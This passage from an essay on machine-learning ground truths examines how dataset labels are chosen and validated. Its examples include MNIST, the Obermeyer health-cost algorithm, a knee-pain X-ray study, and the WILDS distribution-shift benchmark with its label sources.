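
### How a local choice becomes a standard

A choice that suited one project can last for decades if others reuse the data. Denton and colleagues call this process naturalisation. As researchers get used to a data set, they stop noticing the choices that went into it, and papers that introduce data sets often leave out much of the detail. Reuse also makes results comparable, which gives people a reason to keep using a data set even if they know its faults. Jaton (2023), in *Groundwork for AI*, studied a benchmark that a consortium made for personalised cancer immunotherapy. Its accuracy was somewhat disputed, but Högberg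 and colleagues report that researchers kept using it because it was the only one that worked for the task.

They give three further examples of reuse, which differ a good deal in how much harm they show.

MNIST's makers shrank its images of digits from 128 by 128 pixels to 28 by 28 because computers in the 1990s had little memory. Thousands of classifiers since then accept only the small format, so anyone with a sharper scan has to shrink it first. The original reason for the format is gone, but keeping it is mostly an inconvenience, because a digit's label is the same at either size.

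The UCI Adult data set contains records from the 1994 US census, labelled by whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its creators collected it to demonstrate a program for visualising data, and researchers later used it for many other purposes. The original purpose doesn't make the records wrong. The threshold is a bigger problem for anyone who treats the label as a sign of high income, because $50,000 buys much less now than in 1994.

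Developers used publicly available MRI scans as ground truth without knowing that undocumented earlier processing had made the task artificially easy. When they applied a model to newly collected scans, performance dropped by 47%. The old test scores would not have revealed this problem because the test scans had gone through the same processing.

### When does a different choice matter?

Högberg and colleagues write that any ground truth could have been built differently, with "very different outcomes". The possibility of building it differently is hard to deny, but whether the outcomes would be very different depends on the case. Somebody chose where to put zero on the Celsius scale, and thermometers still work equally well in different countries. Similarly, a label could have been different and still work well in another country. To show that it fails there, someone has to test it there,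 as with the MRI scans. We have only a plausible suspicion that the mushroom labels would fail elsewhere.

ImageNet is a useful test of this view because other researchers have built alternatives to it. Accuracy differed widely between the rebuilt test sets, which supports the idea that an accuracy score belongs to its setting. But the ranking of models changed much less, both in that replication and on ImageNot. A model's rank may therefore apply in more settings than its accuracy score does, at least among models built for similar tasks. Jaton's saliency case suggests that rankings no longer carry over when the targets themselves differ.

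The argument also covers two problems that need different solutions. A photograph of a lobster on a plate has the correct label. If a model trained on such photographs fails on lobsters in the sea, the problem is P(x), the mix of inputs, and adding photographs of living lobsters with the same label should help. In the clinic example, the inputs are fine but the label is wrong for setting B, so adding more readings with labels from setting A won't help. Because Högberg and colleagues count the choice of inputs as part of the ground truth, both cases count as "situated", and a developer still has to find out which problem a model has.

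A ground truth isn't defective just because people constructed it. In *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*, Jaton (2021) argues that the biases in a ground truth aren't bad in themselves, because a model needs an outside reference that defines what it should learn and lets people measure how well it does. On this reading, people should judge a bias by whether it suits those who will use the model.

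### Objections and replies

One objection that Högberg and colleagues answer is that ground truths are just the best available representations of natural facts. They reply that anyone who looks at the steps involved will see alternatives that lead to a different ground truth. This shows that alternatives exist, but some are better than others. A defender of the first view could accept the reply and still prefer a biopsy to a glance at a scan.

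Radiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings of the same image. This is evidence against another assumption, that experts are always right or that they record what they see neutrally. The case against this assumption is stronger than the case against the previous one.

A more practical objection is that more data, or more kinds of data, would solve the problem. Högberg and colleagues grant that this might improve performance across contexts, but say no amount of data can remove the contingency of a ground truth. That's true, though most users would presumably settle for the better performance. Whether the added data help seems to depend on whether their labels suit the new setting.

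Finally, some people think that documenting all these choices is too much work. The reply is that some work is necessary if people are to use ground truths appropriately, and that the effort has to be weighed against the harm of overestimating a model and adopting it where it doesn't fit. Högberg and colleagues don't quantify either. The balance probably depends on the stakes, but writing a page of notes on how someone processed a set of MRI scans seems like little work compared with the harm of a 47% drop in performance.

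### Several ground truths for one task

Their main technical proposal is to build more than one ground truth for the same problem and compare the results. They cite the rebuilt ImageNet test sets as a model and want this kind of sensitivity analysis to become standard. They also want data set creators to describe the alternatives they rejected and list the conditions under which their ground truth would suit a new setting. Reviewers of machine-learning papers would check for this.

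In the clinic example, the developer would label the same 1,000 people twice, once with a threshold of 7.0 and once with 6.0. She could do this without new blood readings, and the gap between her model's two scores would show that the threshold matters.

Comparing thresholds is easy here because the data set still contains the readings. If it recorded only "high-risk" and "low-risk", she couldn't relabel anyone, just as later users of the mushroom data can't recover which species were "unknown". So a data set that keeps the raw measurements, the "unknown" answers and each annotator's vote lets later users define ground truths that its makers didn't think of.

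The comparison's usefulness depends on which alternatives someone thinks to try. A developer in setting A who didn't suspect a problem might compare thresholds of 7.0 and 7.1, find almost no difference and conclude that her labels were robust. Even with the right pair of thresholds, she couldn't determine from the two scores which threshold to use in setting B.

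## Third view: a label is a measurement whose validity has to be shown

To choose between 7.0 and 6.0, the developer needs evidence about harm. "High-risk" is a concept, a reading above 7.0 is one way to measure it, and the link between the two could be wrong. On the third view, every label depends on a link like this, and the people who rely on the label should have evidence that the link holds.

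This view comes from psychology and educational testing. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so psychologists infer it from people's answers to test questions. They call a concept of this kind a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which measurements of a construct "actually measure the things that we claim they do", as *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) puts it. In a benchmark, the examples correspond to the test questions and the models to the people taking the test.

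### What a score allows you to conclude

There are two main accounts of what validity belongs to. On one, it belongs to the test itself, for instance because the construct causes the results. On the other, it belongs to the conclusion that someone draws from the results. Freiesleben and Zezulka take the second and write it as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the scores of a set of models F, A is a set of assumptions, and I is the conclusion. To use it, you state the conclusion precisely, list the assumptions that would make it follow, collect evidence for and against each one, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

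On this view, a label can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. A hospital's bills are a good measure for planning next year's budget but may be a poor measure of who is ill.

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five kinds of validity. Broadly, the later ones support more ambitious conclusions:

- Internal validity supports conclusions about new cases from the same source, with labels of the same kind. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams predicted how the lives of American children had turned out at age 15. When researchers resampled the test data, the top-ranked model for school grades changed more than half the time, so the ranking was partly luck.
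- External validity supports conclusions about other data sets and metrics for the same task. ImageNet's ranking of models has a good deal of it and its accuracy scores have little, as the rebuilt test sets showed.
- Content validity supports conclusions about the task as a whole, such as classifying images. Of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet competition, 120 are breeds of dog. The competition also allowed five guesses per image. A model that guessed "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a miniature schnauzer would get full marks, while one that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer would get none.
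- Consequential validity supports decisions about using a model. GraphCast, a neural network, beat a leading physical model on several measures in WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. But the standard measures penalise errors about storms too lightly, and GraphCast doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, which energy planners need.
- Auxiliary validity supports theoretical conclusions about the thing predicted. The best scores in the Fragile Families Challenge ran from 0.23 for material hardship down to 0.03 for layoffs, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. That might suggest that lives are unpredictable, but only if the survey measured everything relevant. Researchers who later interviewed 40 of the children and their families found that it hadn't. One child had better grades than predicted because of a strong social network outside her immediate family,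 which the data didn't cover.

In the clinic example, the model's score of 100% has internal validity but lacks content validity, because "above 7.0" doesn't describe high risk in setting B.

For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude only that higher accuracy is evidence of progress in image classification. They treat validity as a matter of degree and don't say how much evidence is enough, so two careful people could follow their steps and still disagree about whether to use a model.

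### How often researchers check

Hutchinson and colleagues reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing, computer vision and medical imaging, published between 2017 and 2021. The 195 that evaluated a model typically used test data from the same distribution as the training data and reported a single number without error bars. Few broke the results down by group, and none included a fairness analysis. Most of the common metrics treated different kinds of mistake alike, though a missed tumour and a false alarm have very different consequences.

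This is mostly evidence about internal validity. It may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two learning algorithms is better, which Hutchinson and colleagues accept as a legitimate aim. A problem arises when someone uses the same number to predict how well the model will do in a hospital.

Language models make the problem harder because people use benchmarks to attribute general abilities to them, such as moral or legal reasoning. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend two further checks from psychology. Convergent validity means that a measure agrees with other measures of the same or related constructs. Discriminant validity means that it doesn't correlate with things it should be unrelated to. If two benchmarks are meant to test the same ability and only one indicates that a model has it, the validity of at least one is in doubt. PHYBench, the physics benchmark whose grader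 rejected an equivalent expression, had a problem with discriminant validity because part of the score depended on how a model wrote its answer.

Other researchers have begun to build such checks into evaluations of general-purpose systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka point to a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) that starts from the claim someone wants to make about a system. Its approach requires more than the audits of Humanity's Last Exam, which dealt with wrong answers and flawed questions. Even if all 2,500 questions were corrected, anyone using the score to measure research ability would still have to show that models with higher scores do better research.

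### Health costs as a label for health need

The best-known case of a label failing such a test comes from American healthcare. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type cover about 200 million people in the United States each year.

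The algorithm takes a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medications and costs, and produces a risk score for the next. It doesn't use race. The label in its training data was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. At the hospital in the study, patients with scores in the top 3% automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

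Obermeyer and colleagues had the scores, bills and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether patients with the same risk score R had the same average outcome Y, whatever their race:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

This roughly holds when Y is cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average in the following year and White patients $34,059. It fails when Y is health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

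The explanation is that less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, though they had more emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, time off work, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Comparing average bills would have hidden this gap, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average, $8,442 against $7,540.

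A better model of cost would not have helped. If two groups differ in cost at the same level of health, a model that predicts cost accurately has to get their relative health wrong.

### What happened when the label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the same patients, changing only the label. They tested each model on the third of the data they had held back. The table describes the patients that each model placed in the top 3%.

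| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues say that all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, and that the racial make-up of the top group varied far more. That is a fair summary, although the model trained on chronic conditions found about 40% more illness than the one trained on total cost. Each label is defensible. A hospital that wants to save money might prefer avoidable cost, and one that wants to reach the sickest people might prefer chronic conditions.

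The study's most quoted estimate is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill near the cut-off. None of the retrained models selected a share close to 46.5%.

Doctors had the final say on enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. Their share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with the same scores, and 29.2% if it had picked the same number of patients by predicted chronic conditions.

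The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 of its own patients and got the same result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions in Black patients than in White patients with the same scores. The maker and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Part of that improvement is unsurprising, because the new label included health and they measured success by counting illnesses. Still, the result shows that they could reduce the excess without changing the data or the training method.

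### Knee pain and a scale from 1957

In the cost case, a better label was already in the records. A label is harder to fix when it is itself the accepted reference standard. For knee osteoarthritis, that standard is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, which dates from 1957. A radiologist checks an X-ray for signs such as bony spurs and a narrowed joint space, then grades the knee from 0 to 4. Grade 2 or above usually counts as osteoarthritis. Kellgren and Lawrence developed the scale on white British patients, so it's an open question whether it is valid for other populations, as it is for the bone-age atlas and reference values for lung function.

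Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. One explanation is that something outside the knee, such as stress or isolation, makes the pain worse. Another is that their knees have damage that the scale doesn't record. Surgery can help only with the damage.

A team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley used a neural network to look for such damage. The team had X-rays of 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person had also filled in a questionnaire about pain during everyday movements, which gives a score from 0 to 100 for each knee, with lower scores for worse pain. The study went roughly like this:

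1. Train the network to predict the reported pain score from the X-ray, using 2,877 of the patients. The network also learned to predict the Kellgren-Lawrence grade and 18 other features as a side task, to steer it towards medically meaningful parts of the image.
2. Run it on the other 1,295 patients and treat its prediction as a new measure of severity.
3. Convert each Kellgren-Lawrence grade into the pain score that it predicts, so that both measures are on the same scale.
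4. For each measure, fit the equation pain = a + b × group + c × severity. Here b is the gap in pain between groups among people with the same severity.

| Comparison | Explained by Kellgren-Lawrence grade | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 8% | 30% |

Adjusting for the Kellgren-Lawrence grade reduced the racial gap from 10.6 points to 9.7, while adjusting for the network's prediction reduced it to 6.1. If surgeons had used the network's measure instead of the grade, with the same number of knees counted as severe, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for a replacement would have risen from 11% to 22%. This eligibility result is also a simulation, because the team didn't observe how surgeons decide.

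### What the knee study can't show about causes

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, wrote that the team had set out to answer "definitively" whether the extra pain came from outside the knee. According to slides on the National Academies website, if you can predict pain from an image of the knee, then the pain is in the knee. This doesn't follow, because years of heavy work might damage a knee in ways that an X-ray shows and also cause stress that makes pain worse. The network could then predict some of the stress-related pain from the damage, even though the damage didn't cause that pain.

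In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling (2022) similarly criticize the team for assuming causes inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. The team couldn't identify which features of the knee the network was using. More data of the same kind might not settle the matter. In an essay reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) explain that many different causal models can fit the same data, so researchers also need experiments or expert knowledge.

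Another worry is that the network may have partly recognised race. If it had learned that Black patients tend to report more pain, and could tell from an X-ray who was Black, its predictions would explain some of the racial gap without detecting any extra damage. The network predicted pain better than the Kellgren-Lawrence grade even within racial groups, so it learned something besides race, but part of the 43% could still come from race.

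In another experiment, the team removed all Black patients from the training data, so the network couldn't learn any link between being Black and reporting pain. It still explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the Kellgren-Lawrence grade did, which works out to about a fifth of the gap. Networks trained on equally large but diverse data explained 4.9 times as much as the grade did, on average. So some of the gain probably comes from visible features that the old scale misses in patients of any race.

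Neither measure predicts an individual's pain well. The Kellgren-Lawrence grade accounts for 10% of the variation in pain scores and the network for 16%. More than half of the racial gap in pain remains after adjusting for the network's prediction. That remainder could come from damage that X-rays don't show, from causes outside the knee, or from both.

### Reported pain and diagnoses depend on society too

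The main objection to the third view is that the evidence for a label also has a social history. The knee study replaced a grade made by British doctors with a questionnaire. *Radiographic Knee Osteoarthritis and Knee Pain* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) lists mood, expectations, past experience and culture among the influences on people's answers. It also reports that osteoarthritis was about equally common on X-rays in Beijing and in Wuchuan, a rural county in Inner Mongolia, but that osteoarthritis with symptoms was twice as common in Wuchuan. A network trained on pain reports from one of these places might be wrong about the other. A supporter of the second view would say that the team had only replaced one situated ground truth with another.

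One reply is to choose a comparison in which the social influences cancel out. Wang and colleagues studied people whose two knees differed in pain. Mood, schooling and culture are the same for both knees, so they can't explain the difference. The table gives the odds of frequent pain in a knee with grade 3 or 4, relative to a knee with grade 0.

| Group | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
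| Urban Chinese | 16.8 | 5.3 to 53.2 |
| Rural Chinese | 9.4 | 1.7 to 52.5 |
| Japanese | 24.2 | 4.8 to 121.8 |
| Korean | 10.0 | 2.0 to 49.9 |
| African-American | 8.5 | 3.6 to 20.3 |
| White American | 15.8 | 10.1 to 24.8 |

The British scale therefore carries information about pain in all these groups. It may carry less for some of them, but the intervals are wide and overlap, so this is unclear. The design also can't show why one group reports more pain than another, because it removes all differences between people, including social ones.

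A more general reply is that researchers can check several imperfect measures against one another, which is the idea behind convergent validity. The network's measure passed one such check. People whose X-rays it scored as worse were more likely to be in severe pain at later visits, even after the team adjusted for their pain at the start. Their Kellgren-Lawrence grades, which don't depend on patients' reports of pain, also tended to get worse, though this effect was small. Another check was less clear. For the 22% of observations with an MRI scan, racial differences in pain remained after the team adjusted for radiologists' readings of the scans. Either the readings miss the same damage that Kellgren-Lawrence grades miss, or that part of the pain has causes outside the knee.

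Agreement between measures, like a majority vote among annotators, is useful only if they don't share the same errors. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, costs depend on what care people receive, diagnoses on what doctors notice and record, and blood tests mainly on the body. Both the diagnoses and the blood tests indicated that Black patients were sicker than their scores suggested, and record-keeping probably doesn't explain their higher blood sugar.

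But all three depend on the patient seeing a doctor. If Black patients were less likely to do so, some of their illnesses would be missing from the diagnoses as well as the bills, and the true gap in health would be larger than the study found. A model trained to predict chronic conditions would then underestimate their needs too, though probably by less than one trained to predict cost. To check this, researchers would need data on people who don't seek care, perhaps from a household survey that measures blood pressure.

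## Fourth view: the problem is shift in the data, to be measured and trained against

Obermeyer and colleagues could question a label because they had diagnoses and blood tests for the same patients. Researchers who work on robustness usually have only one label per example, and they take it as given. They measure how much worse a model does on people or places missing from its training data, then look for training methods that reduce this drop in performance.

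The case for this view is mostly practical. A hospital thinking of buying a model can't wait for researchers to settle what the labels mean, but it can find out how similar models have done in hospitals they weren't trained on. And once there is a data set with a score, anyone can test whether a new training method raises the score.

For years, researchers studied artificial shifts, such as changing the colours of MNIST's digits or training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, accept that such tests are clean but point out that success on them often doesn't carry over to real shifts. One method that improved results on a standard image data set consistently worsened them on real satellite images.

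### How WILDS is built

WILDS is a collection of ten data sets, adapted from existing ones, on subjects from wildlife to computer code. Each example has an input x, a label y and a domain d, which records where the example belongs, such as a hospital, a camera or a country. The examples in domain d follow a distribution P_d, and the training and test data mix the domains in different proportions:

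P_train = Σ q_train(d) × P_d

P_test = Σ q_test(d) × P_d

The sums run over all domains, and the weights q(d) add up to 1. There are two basic settings:

- In domain generalization, the test domains are absent from the training data. Camelyon17, for example, contains images of lymph-node tissue from five Dutch hospitals. Three supply the training data and another supplies the test data, so q_test is 1 for a hospital whose q_train is 0.
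- In subpopulation shift, every test domain also appears in training, but the proportions change. The score is usually the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, as if the test data contained only that group.

Some of the data sets combine the two. FMoW, a set of satellite images, has training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards, and the score is a model's lowest accuracy across five world regions.

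The formula doesn't restrict how the domains differ. P_d is a distribution over labels as well as inputs, so the same input could have different labels in two domains. WILDS therefore allows for concept shift in principle, and the amount depends on which data sets it includes.

Koh and colleagues had three criteria for choosing them:

1. The shift causes a large drop in the performance of standard models.
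2. The task, the metric and the split between training and test data resemble real use. In the wildlife set, for example, every species counts equally towards the score, because conservationists care most about rare animals and these would hardly affect plain accuracy.
3. A model has a fair chance of learning to cope, which Koh and colleagues call "potential leverage". No model can handle arbitrary changes, so the training data come from several domains, with tags that a training method can use to work out what varies between them.

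### What to compare the score with

A model may score lower in a new place simply because the task is harder there. In GlobalWheat, a model has to find every head of wheat in a photograph of a field. A model trained on European fields scored 77.1% on other photographs from the same sources and 51.2% on fields in other parts of the world. But wheat grows more densely in some regions, and tightly packed heads are hard to tell apart even for a model trained on many of them.

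To separate the two explanations, you keep the test data fixed and change the training data. Ideally, you would train a second model entirely on the test population, but there are rarely enough labelled examples. Koh and colleagues use a compromise called the mixed-to-test comparison. For wheat, it goes like this:

1. Take half of the test photographs from each session of picture-taking.
2. Put them into the training set in place of some of the European ones, so that its size stays the same.
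3. Train a second model on the mixture.
4. Test both models on the remaining half.

The second model scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%. By this estimate, the shift accounts for about 14 of the 26 points, and the rest probably reflects harder photographs. The shift's effect could be somewhat larger, because the second model also had to fit European fields.

### The drops in the original study

The table gives results for standard models of the time, such as ResNet for images and DistilBERT for text, trained in the ordinary way. These results show where this research started, and current models may do better.

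| Data set | Task | Domains | Same test data for both scores? | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | animal species in photographs | camera traps | no | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | tumour in tissue images | hospitals | no | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| RxRx1 | genetic treatment of cells | laboratory batches | yes | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | biological activity of molecules | molecular structures | no | 34.4 | 27.2 |
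| GlobalWheat | wheat heads in photographs | places and times | yes | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| CivilComments | toxic comments | groups mentioned | no | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| FMoW | land use in satellite images | years and regions | yes | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| PovertyMap | wealth from satellite images | countries, urban or rural | yes | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Amazon | star ratings of reviews | reviewers | no | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | next word in computer code | code repositories | no | 75.4 | 67.9 |

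Most of the figures are percentages of correct answers. PovertyMap's are correlations between predicted and recorded wealth, and iWildCam and OGB-MolPCBA use other measures on a scale of 0 to 100.

Only four of the ten comparisons hold the test data fixed, and some of the others need careful interpretation. Camelyon17's drop of 22.9 points is measured between different hospitals. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training data, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the drop does come from the shift. But they had chosen this hospital for testing because its images looked the most unusual. Accuracy was 84.9% at another hospital that supplied no training data, though that figure is slightly inflated because they used this hospital to decide when to stop training. The test result also varied a lot between training runs with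 different random starting points, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. The 70.3% test accuracy is therefore not a reliable estimate of the accuracy to expect at a typical new hospital.

The CivilComments drop compares average accuracy on all comments with accuracy on the worst of 16 groups. Each group pairs one of eight identities that a comment might mention, such as female, Muslim or Black, with one of the two labels. Toxic comments are rare, so a model that leans towards "not toxic" will be right about most comments but wrong about many of the toxic ones. On toxic comments that mention smaller religions, for example, the model was right only 57.4% of the time. The drop therefore has more to do with the rarity of the toxic label than with identity.

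In PovertyMap, the correlation over all villages fell only from 0.83 to 0.78. The larger drop in the table is in the lower of the two correlations calculated separately for rural and urban areas. In a new country, the model could still tell towns from countryside but was worse at ranking villages against each other.

On FMoW, the model's accuracy was lowest in Africa, at 32.3%, compared with 55% to 59% in the other four regions. On images from before 2013, its accuracy in Africa was 69.1%, among its best results. A shortage of African training images can't be the whole explanation, because Oceania also had few images and accuracy there fell much less.

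### Four ways to train a model

Koh and colleagues then tested whether other training methods would reduce the drops:

- Empirical risk minimization (ERM) is the ordinary method. It makes the average error on the training examples as small as possible and ignores their domains.
- CORAL adds a penalty when the model's internal features have different averages and covariances in different domains. If the features look alike in every hospital, the model can't rely so easily on the quirks of one.
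- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) adds a penalty when the best way to turn features into answers differs between domains. A forest background might predict a species at one camera and not at another, so IRM should discourage the model from using it.
- Group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimization, minimises the error in the worst domain instead of the average: min over f of max over d of E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where the average E is over examples from domain d.

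| Data set | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Of the ten data sets, only CivilComments improved clearly. Even there, simply showing the model toxic and non-toxic comments equally often did almost as well, raising worst-group accuracy to 69.2%. The versions of CORAL and IRM in the table also rebalance the data, and their penalties seem to have added little. On most data sets, the weakest penalty the researchers tried worked best.

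Koh and colleagues were still optimistic, because most of these methods were designed for other problems and WILDS has many more training domains than earlier benchmarks. Their optimism was reasonable, but no method of this kind can find a single rule where none exists. Suppose a developer trains a model on patients from both clinics in the earlier example, using A's labels for A, B's labels for B, and the blood reading as the only input. Each clinic has 1,000 patients, 150 of whom have readings spread evenly between 6.0 and 7.0. Group DRO would set the threshold at about 6.5 to minimize the worse clinic's error. The model would then misclassify about 75 patients in each clinic, using a threshold that doctors at both clinics reject. Telling the model which clinic a patient is in would solve this, but only because the developer already has B's labels.

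### Adding data without labels

Labels are expensive, while hospitals and satellites produce images all the time. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten data sets and left the test sets as they were. They tried three ways of using the new examples:

- Make the model's features similar in the labelled and unlabelled data, as CORAL does.
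- Let the model label the new examples itself and then train on its own answers. Noisy Student is a method of this type.
- Train the model first on a task that needs no labels, and then on the labelled data. SwAV, for instance, learns to group similar images.

Most methods did no better than ordinary training, and the only clear successes were on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On Camelyon17, randomly altering the training images, including their colours, raised accuracy at the test hospital from 70.8% to 82.0%. SwAV raised it to 91.4%, close to the 92.3% that the same model scored at the training hospitals.

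This is some of the best evidence for the fourth view. The hospitals differ mainly in the dyes that make tissue visible under a microscope. Pathologists outlined the tumours on every slide, and an image from any hospital is labelled "tumour" if at least one pixel in its central square lies inside an outline. A pinker dye doesn't change the correct label, so the shift is close to a pure covariate shift, and a model should learn to ignore colour.

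The gain on FMoW was much smaller, from 34.8% to 37.8% with Noisy Student. When Sagawa and colleagues gave the model the true labels for the extra images, accuracy in the worst region rose to 58.7%. They conclude that unlabelled data could be put to better use. But some of what the labels add may not be recoverable from the images alone, and we can't tell from these figures which explanation is right. Either way, a user in a new setting usually lacks labels from it.

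Self-training has a weakness if the convention is unsuitable. A model that has learned the 7.0 rule would label setting B's readings by that rule and then learn from those labels.

### Who decided what counts as toxic

For three of the data sets, the labels depend on contestable social judgements, so it matters where they came from.

The comments in CivilComments come from a news discussion platform that closed in 2017. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019), Borkan, Dixon and colleagues at Google's Jigsaw unit had crowd workers rate about 1.8 million of them as "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic". A toxic comment is so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it would make someone want to leave the conversation. According to *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023), ten people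 rated each comment, though more than a hundred rated some.

The definition doesn't specify who the "someone" is, so each annotator has to imagine that person. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the labels are reliable and that this doesn't always hold. To limit the problem, they collected many ratings per comment and added a second test set of simple invented sentences meant to be clearly toxic or clearly harmless. But extra ratings don't help if most of the annotators share an unsuitable standard.

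WILDS reduces the ratings to a majority vote. A comment that six of ten annotators find toxic gets the same label as one that all ten find toxic, and a model that classifies the first comment as non-toxic, as the other four annotators did, is scored as wrong.

The score is still useful. One of Koh and colleagues' balanced models wrongly flagged 7.4% of non-toxic comments that mentioned Christians, but 27.8% of those that mentioned Black people. This is probably partly because annotators rated comments about some groups as toxic more often. For example, they rated 28.4% of comments that mentioned gay people as toxic, compared with 8.0% of all comments. A model can then treat the mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. The resulting errors are failures by the annotators' own standard, so we can recognise them without agreeing on what toxicity is.

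The domain tags can't show whether that standard suits the people mentioned, because they record which groups a comment mentions, not who wrote or rated it. Finding out whether different raters would produce a different model requires recruiting them, as *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) did with separate pools of LGBTQ and African American raters. Koh and colleagues also suspect that annotators disagree more about comments on some groups, which would lower the best achievable score for those groups. They couldn't check this by training a model on each group alone, because the groups were too small. For example, comments that mention Black people make up less than 4% of the training data.

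### One wealth index for 23 countries

PovertyMap's labels come from Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*. They had survey answers from more than 500,000 households in 19,669 African villages and neighbourhoods about which assets each household owned. They turned the answers into a single number:

wealth index = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

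Here a₁ to aₖ are a household's answers and w₁ to wₖ are weights. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, picks the weights that make the index vary as much as possible between households, which gives large weights to possessions that households tend to own together. A village's label is the average index of its surveyed households.

Yeh and colleagues used one set of weights for all 23 countries so that the index would mean the same thing everywhere. They note that this assumes each asset contributes similarly to wealth in every country. If mostly rich households own motorbikes in one country but ordinary households own them in another, no single weight will be right for both.

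Koh and colleagues describe a similar problem in the inputs. A metal roof is a sign of relative wealth in Kenya and Uganda, but may be a sign of poverty in some other countries. A model that has learned the Kenyan pattern would make mistakes in those countries, and the mistakes would lower its score because the labels come from the survey. If the meaning of a surveyed possession changes between countries, the label is also wrong, and a model could match it perfectly without anyone noticing the error.

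Some evidence is reassuring in this case. Yeh and colleagues recalculated the index with weights that could differ by country and year and got very similar results. They also compared it with household spending in the few countries that had the data, and it explained about half of the variation. *Global poverty estimation using private and public sector big data sources*, which uses the same kind of index, advises readers to treat it as an indicator of economic status more than a strict measure of poverty. Proponents of the third view want checks of this kind, and these come from outside the benchmark.

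Another choice is what to compare a village with. *Spatially Adaptive Convolutional Networks with Coordinate-Conditioned Layers* uses wealth scores from the same survey programme but subtracts each country's average. In PovertyMap, these averages run from about −0.4 to +0.8. After the subtraction, a village at 0.2 would get a positive label in the poorest country and a negative one in the richest, whereas in the pooled index it gets 0.2 in both. An aid agency choosing between countries would want the pooled index, while a government ranking its own villages might prefer scores relative to the national average. Within a single country, both kinds of score give the same correlation with a model's predictions, but across several countries they generally don't.

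The survey also adds noise, because its organisers protect privacy by shifting the recorded locations by up to 10 kilometres in the countryside and 2 kilometres in towns. Some apparent model error is therefore a mismatch between the image and the place surveyed. Yeh and colleagues found that their satellite estimates agreed with independent census data almost as well as the survey did.

### Sixty-two kinds of land use

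Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2017) explain in *Functional Map of the World* (FMoW) how they chose the dataset's 62 categories. They worked at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and DigitalGlobe, a satellite company. They wanted between 50 and 100 categories and looked for them in the tags used by OpenStreetMap, a volunteer mapping project, and in a NATO dictionary of geographical features.

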